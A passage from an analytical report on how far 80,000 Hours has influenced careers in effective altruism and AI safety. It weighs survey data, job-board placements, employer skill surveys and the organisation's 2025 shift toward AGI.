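Of the 2,138 respondents to the 2022 user survey, 1,021 said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact and 26 said it had reduced it. The complaints included demoralization and being steered into careers that were a poor fit. Staff identified 266 criteria-based plan changes, but considered only 19 to be among the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 moderately impressive.

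Because the threshold was 30%, 80,000 Hours may have caused fewer than 266 changes. If everyone had put the chance at exactly 30%, we would expect 80,000 Hours to have caused about 80 of them, with the rest happening anyway. The estimate would be higher if many people gave higher chances, but it would still depend on their guesses.

When 80,000 Hours asked respondents which resource connected with effective altruism had most influenced their careers, 61% named 80,000 Hours itself. Only 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism, although 59% said it had influenced their plans. Most respondents (also 61%) had already heard of effective altruism when they first came across 80,000 Hours, so it often influenced people who were already interested.

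Recruitment was a bigger problem here than in the EA Survey. 80,000 Hours advertised this survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and through online ads. It also emailed everyone it had advised, people whose plan changes it had already rated, and people from an internal list of users it had helped to get jobs. Team leads sent personal messages to people their programs had affected. Some emails went to applicants the advisers had turned down, which may have brought in more critical views. Even so, the 61% comes from an audience chosen partly for having benefited from 80,000 Hours, and that group can't be removed to leave a neutral sample of effective altruists.

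### Placements up to 2026

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it knew of 142 people who had landed opportunities in 2024 that they found on its job board. It thought the true number of placements might be up to three times higher. These opportunities include grants and volunteer projects as well as paid jobs.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 describes a survey of 91 organizations that found around 181 new placements attributable to the job board. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. Employers have less reason than grateful users to overstate the influence of 80,000 Hours, and a hire is a more concrete outcome than a changed intention. But without the board, a successful applicant might have seen the same vacancy elsewhere, or the employer might have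 hired someone almost as good.

The headhunting service tries harder to deal with this problem. 80,000 Hours restarted it in 2023, and by mid-2025 had carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference. It describes 15 cases in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person and the person had not applied another way. This is fairly good evidence that the search affected who got the job, though the new employee might have found equally useful work elsewhere. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours acknowledged in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that roughly half the people hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database.

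80,000 Hours has also found that a larger audience does not reliably bring in the people it most wants to reach. It spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and its newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. But an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that attracting especially promising users through the ads cost more than 80,000 Hours had hoped, and it cut its ad spending.

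### Influence and impact

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show whether the influence was good. In Ardenlk's *Request for input* (2022), 80,000 Hours asked how it had affected the direction of the community. The economist David Reinstein complained that it had pushed aside causes that weren't focused on the long-term future. He thought this had made people interested in global health or animals feel devalued, and might have led them to engage less.

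The same disagreement came up in the discussion of Tan's *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (2024), a study of funding for organizations that support the movement. One of 80,000 Hours' largest donors from 2014 to 2018 accepted that it had enormous influence, but said the EA Survey was irrelevant because "influence is not impact". If 80,000 Hours is wrong to put AI first, every person it persuades to leave valuable work for AI safety is a loss. He added that some people who share its concern about AI also object, because they think it has sent people to companies that make AI more powerful.

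The donor described two invented people to show how this could happen. One gives up donating because she comes to believe her career matters more, then fails to get any of the recommended jobs. The other leaves useful work for a job in AI that suits him less, partly because he assumes the movement's leaders know best. Either could truthfully say in a survey that 80,000 Hours had influenced their plans.

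David Moss, one of the EA Survey's authors, replied that much of what 80,000 Hours does could be valuable to people with very different priorities. It introduces people to the movement, keeps them involved and gives them useful ideas and contacts. In the 2022 wave, 28.6% of those who first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours gave global poverty the highest rating, compared with 28.7% of all respondents. The figures for animal welfare were 9.6% and 11.8%. Because it recruits so many people, 80,000 Hours was also the second-largest source of respondents who gave global poverty the highest rating, after personal contacts.

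Moss's figures are good evidence against the idea that 80,000 Hours brings in only people worried about AI. They are less useful against the donor's main objection, because they cover the causes its recruits rate highly but not the jobs they take. A respondent could give global poverty the top rating and still have left a global health charity on 80,000 Hours' advice. An 80,000 Hours employee in the discussion agreed that people who reject its view of AI will reasonably disagree with much of its strategy.

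## What the data suggest about people moving into AI safety

The dispute over 80,000 Hours depends partly on what the people it persuades about AI go on to do. Someone can think AI risk is important without wanting to work on it, such as a biology student who plans to develop vaccines, or a machine learning engineer who has the skills an AI safety group needs but doesn't want to leave her current job. Many who do want to work on it lack the skills or never find a job. The EA Survey has good data on priorities and some older data on interest and skills, but very little on who holds a job in the field.

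### Who thinks AI risk is important

About 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and 35% gave them the highest rating, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. People could give the highest rating to several causes, so AI was not necessarily the main concern of everyone in the 35%.

The average rating for AI has risen steadily since the survey first included it. Different people answered each wave, so the rise doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than less engaged ones. Since the survey probably over-represents the highly engaged, the movement as a whole may be less concerned about AI than the respondents are.

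The 2019 wave has more direct evidence of people changing their minds. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% prioritized a different cause from the one they had favoured when they first got involved. In its summary, Rethink Charity reports that 57% of these people had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards reducing long-term and existential risks. (The body of the report gives the second figure as 53%.)

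Rethink Charity had to infer where people had moved to, because the survey asked only which cause they had started with. It used a separate question, which made everyone choose one of five broad areas, to count how many of those who had changed cause chose "Long Term Future". They were more likely to choose it than the whole sample, 41% of whom did, but not overwhelmingly so. Someone who had left AI for pandemic prevention would also count as having moved towards the long-term future. So might someone worried about climate change, since 46% of those who gave climate change top priority chose this area. In the more specific ratings, AI was the most common top priority among people who had started with global poverty or animal welfare, but most of them had moved to causes other than AI.

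Respondents coached by 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term category than otherwise similar respondents (95% confidence interval: 7 to 23 points). The coaching may have changed some minds. But according to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), its advisers were already prioritizing people interested in AI risk. If they had a similar preference in 2019, that would produce the same pattern even if the coaching changed nobody's mind.

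### Who wants to work on it, and who has the skills

Respondents to the 2019 survey also said which causes they were working on and which they wanted a career in. In the body of Rethink Charity's report, improving rationality, decision-making and science came first on both lists, and AI risk came second. The report's summary puts AI risk first on both, which seems to be a mistake, because that ranking matches the results for people who had worked at EA organizations rather than for the whole sample.

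"Working on" a cause included researching or studying it, so an undergraduate writing a dissertation about AI could count the same as a full-time researcher. We therefore can't tell from the ranking how many respondents had jobs in AI safety.

Relevant experience was much rarer than interest. Of the 1,206 people who listed areas where they had at least three years' experience, 103 (8.5%) listed machine learning and 13 (1%) listed technical AI safety. Both were more common among LessWrong members, at 14% and 4%. Rethink Charity saw no sign that people who joined the movement more recently had more technical AI safety experience than those who joined earlier, but with only 13 people a trend would be very hard to detect.

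The 13 exclude any AI safety researchers who entered the field after the middle of 2016, because they would have had less than three years of experience. The 103 also don't include everyone who could have moved into the field, since a physicist or software engineer can learn machine learning, and people in policy or operations may not need it.

### Why the newer career questions don't help

In 2024, 18.5% of respondents chose research as their main career strategy, but the published figures do not divide them by cause. An economist who studies malaria nets and a computer scientist who studies deception in language models would both choose research. The figures for government and policy are not divided by cause either. Someone who runs the office of an AI safety charity would probably choose organization-building, as would her counterpart at an animal charity.

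If researchers have the same priorities as everyone else and work on the cause they rate highest, about 6.5% of respondents do AI safety research (the 18.5% in research multiplied by the 35% who rate AI a top priority). The true figure could be higher, because highly engaged respondents favour both research and AI, or lower, because some of those who chose research are still students.

For 28.7% of respondents, the main approach to doing good was full-time work on a cause. That figure covers every cause, so the share working full-time on AI safety as their main approach must be smaller, probably by a lot.

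### What employers said they needed

Employers have described the shortage of skills from their side. In mid-2018, for 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), staff surveyed 37 people, most of them leaders at organizations connected with the movement. Each could name up to six kinds of talent that their own organization would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that the movement as a whole would need:

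| Skill | Own organization | EA as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Government and policy | 7 | 23 |
| Operations | 20 | 21 |
| Machine learning or AI expertise | 11 | 19 |
| Management | 20 | 17 |
| General research | 19 | 14 |
| Software development | 4 | 2 |

Policy expertise ranked first among the movement's needs, yet only seven people expected their own organization to need more of it. Some may have been thinking of government jobs, which they couldn't offer. More people also thought the movement needed AI expertise than expected their own organization to need it, though the gap was smaller.

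A skill can score low and still be useful. 80,000 Hours suspected that software development scored badly because the movement already had many people who could do it. This fits the 2019 EA Survey, in which software engineering was the most common area of experience.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities* repeated the question in 2019, and 33 of 56 people replied. Government and policy expertise made up 12.9% of all the choices for the movement as a whole, management 12.3%, and AI expertise about 7%. These are shares of choices rather than of people. The 33 respondents made 351 choices across the two questions, so 7% of the choices on one question would come from about 12 people, or over a third of the group.

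Rethink Charity compared this ranking with the skills in the EA Survey and suggested that respondents had too little experience in technical AI safety and perhaps too much in machine learning. The leaders' answers don't support that distinction, because their survey combined machine learning and technical AI expertise in one category.

The Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledged that the 2019 leaders' event leaned towards people focused on the long-term future and did not represent the wider movement. Even so, few respondents worked for technical AI groups. Only one worked for DeepMind and one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with six for the funder Open Philanthropy.

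In 2024, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for decision-makers at the movement's core community-building organizations. Respondents rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills, from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8, and philosophical training had the lowest, 3.0. They rated many technical skills below management and media experience.

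This was not because the group cared little about AI. On average, they thought 26.8% of the movement's money should go to AI safety, more than to any other cause. But the organizers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding, so the group was not especially well placed to judge what a technical research team needs.

### Needs and vacancies

A ranking of needed skills doesn't show how many jobs are open for each one. For example, ten AI safety groups could all rate leadership 7 out of 7 and junior research 4, even if every group had a director who planned to stay and was looking for three junior researchers. Someone who trained for leadership because it ranked highest would find no leadership openings at these groups, although they would have 30 openings for junior researchers.

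Employers may also want more people than they can take on. In 2019, the leaders often told the Centre for Effective Altruism that they lacked the capacity to manage and train new staff. One said their organization could hire more researchers if it could offer them better supervision. Another respondent thought that the movement focused disproportionately on AI, and that this had frustrated many people who had trouble contributing.

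More recently, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes a survey of 38 people at leading AI safety organizations. Respondents found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. For roles outside technical research, several thought that people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship. If they are right, the EA Survey's three-year threshold leaves out many people employers would consider.

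At the time, the 80,000 Hours job board listed more than 300 AI safety roles. This is closer to a count of vacancies, although it covers only jobs the staff found and thought worth listing. Barnes, who manages the board, has also explained that well-qualified applicants still get rejected because the roles often require a particular set of skills and a lot of background knowledge, and because an organization that wants more people working on a problem may not have enough managers to supervise them.

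### How people entered the field

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) surveyed about 200 people, most of whom were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-term future. It asked them what had led them to this work. Much of the work concerns AI, but not all of it, so the results are not specific to AI safety.

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reports how respondents divided credit among the largest influences on their expected impact. Organizations received roughly 40%, conversations and other personal contact 30%, books and other content 15%, and local groups and discussion forums 10%. 80,000 Hours was one of seven influences that did well across several measures. The others included university and local groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer.

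Open Philanthropy's survey is better evidence than the EA Survey that 80,000 Hours has influenced people who went on to work on problems such as AI safety. But Open Philanthropy mostly invited people its staff or advisers knew and thought promising. It reports that respondents were much more engaged with the movement than those in the EA Survey, and that 44% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. Someone who had reached AI safety through an ordinary computer science department, without meeting anyone in the movement, was unlikely to be invited.

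Rose also acknowledges that the survey mainly covers success stories. Suppose 80,000 Hours encouraged 100 people to enter the field, of whom ten succeeded and 90 gave up. A survey of the ten would make the advice look very effective. Without the other 90, we can't tell how often encouragement leads to a job, or what harm it does to those who fail. The answers are also old, since Rose thinks most of the influences they describe date from 2015 to 2018.

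### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the numbers of technical AI safety organizations and full-time staff have been growing by 21–24% a year, which would double them about every three and a half years. This is good evidence that people are entering the field, but it does not show how many. If a field of 1,000 people grows by 22% in a year while 100 people leave, 320 must have joined. The growth rate also does not show how many new entrants came through effective altruism.

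80,000 Hours (2026) says in its strategy that "only a few thousand" people are working on the most serious risks from advanced AI. These risks include extreme concentration of power and the use of AI to create biological weapons, so the group is broader than McAleese's technical category. About 650 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI a top priority, but the survey does not show how many of them were among those few thousand.

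The overlap between effective altruism and AI safety may shrink as the field grows. Rethink Priorities found that, of the statements about AI put to attendees of the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, they agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism. If that happens, a survey of effective altruists will capture a smaller share of the field, even if it reaches as many AI safety staff as before.

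### 80,000 Hours' shift towards AI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go safely (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours argued that AGI could arrive soon, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence laws and norms. It called the decision a bet that might not succeed, and said it still did not think everyone seeking to do the most good should work on AI.

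The shift affected some services more than others. The website would publish hardly any new articles on topics unrelated to AI, though the old ones would stay up. The job board would still list jobs outside AI, but more selectively.

80,000 Hours narrowed its job board further in July 2026. It stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). It kept junior jobs in these areas, partly because it hoped people would later use the skills they gained to work on AI. The change makes the board less useful to experienced global health workers who want to stay in that field, although the board now links more prominently to other job boards.

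80,000 Hours' published figures do not yet show whether the shift has moved more people into AI safety. About 88% of the job board's users since March 2025 have clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, but 80,000 Hours gives no comparable figure from before the shift. The staff had also been experimenting with ways to make AI jobs more prominent, which could have increased clicks on them. The figure does not measure how many users went on to take those jobs.

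Hires would be better evidence, but the totals 80,000 Hours reports for its job board do not separate AI safety from other causes. The employers it surveyed about the board in the second half of 2025 also reported more low-quality candidates than in 2024. Growing interest in a field can therefore mean more competition and more work for recruiters without a matching rise in hires.

Other published results measure activity and attention. In 2025, 80,000 Hours began offering advice to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply. The first long video on its new AI channel had 5.1 million views by its 2025 review. Some viewers may have changed careers, but the view count doesn't show how many.

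To measure the effect of the shift, 80,000 Hours would need to compare the number of people it helped into AI safety jobs before and after March 2025. It would also need to allow for the field's existing growth, since a field growing by more than a fifth each year would hire more people anyway. The latest wave of the EA Survey predates the shift, so the survey cannot yet be used to measure its effect.
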